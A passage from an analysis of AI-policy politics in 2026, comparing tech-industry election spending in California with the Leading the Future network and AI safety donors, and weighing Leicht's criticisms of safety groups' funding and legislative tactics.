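California's legislative races are the best comparison, because the movement had little visible part in them. Technology companies and investors spent at least $50 million there, almost as much as Leading the Future spent nationally, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *After Silicon Valley spending spree, more moderate Democrats are heading to California's*. Much of the money helped moderate Democrats defeat union-backed rivals. In one Assembly primary, outside groups spent $9.2 million opposing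 Ada Briceño, a labour leader, and supporting her main Democratic competitor. Most of that came from Airbnb, Meta, Google and the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen. Almost all of the technology donors' preferred candidates won.

Not all of this money was about AI, and Larsen himself wanted to stop the construction of data centres until the state regulated AI further. But Meta created one of its committees specifically to elect legislators who favour "AI innovation". Large technology companies were evidently willing to spend heavily on elections even without an opponent from effective altruism.

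Without effective altruism, the industry would very probably still have built a network like Leading the Future, though it might have chosen a different first target and spent less on stopping frontier safety bills. The movement's influence is clearer among the industry's opponents. Anthropic and donors from the AI safety community enabled them to match the industry's spending, which turned the Bores primary into one of the most expensive contests of the year.

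### Leicht's warning about safety money

Leicht expects much more money to come in once Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public and many of their employees become rich. If the money goes "too narrowly and visibly" to a few groups, he argues, it will provoke opponents and make people suspicious of the cause. He would rather fund many organisations with different politics, so that a politician who cares about safety but disagrees with ARI can turn to another group.

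The events of 2026 support his account of how political money provokes people, but the best example is the industry's spending through Leading the Future, which announced its intentions loudly, attacked one legislator and gave safety donors a reason to spend. The reaction to Public First was milder. Transformer criticised its secrecy. The White House campaign against effective altruism added to public suspicion of Anthropic's motives, but it began after Amodei's call for a slowdown, not after the Bores primary.

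Leicht's objection to the safety groups' tactics is harder to answer. They rejected the Great American AI Act because they expected a better offer later. So far they have been right, since Trahan's revised bill would leave stronger state laws in force and add rules for AI systems that help build their successors. Leicht admits that the June draft would probably have failed anyway. But Trahan's bill may lose its Republican co-author. A Senate minority can block most bills that lack 60 votes to proceed, so even a united Democratic Party would need four Republicans, and Trump could still veto the result.
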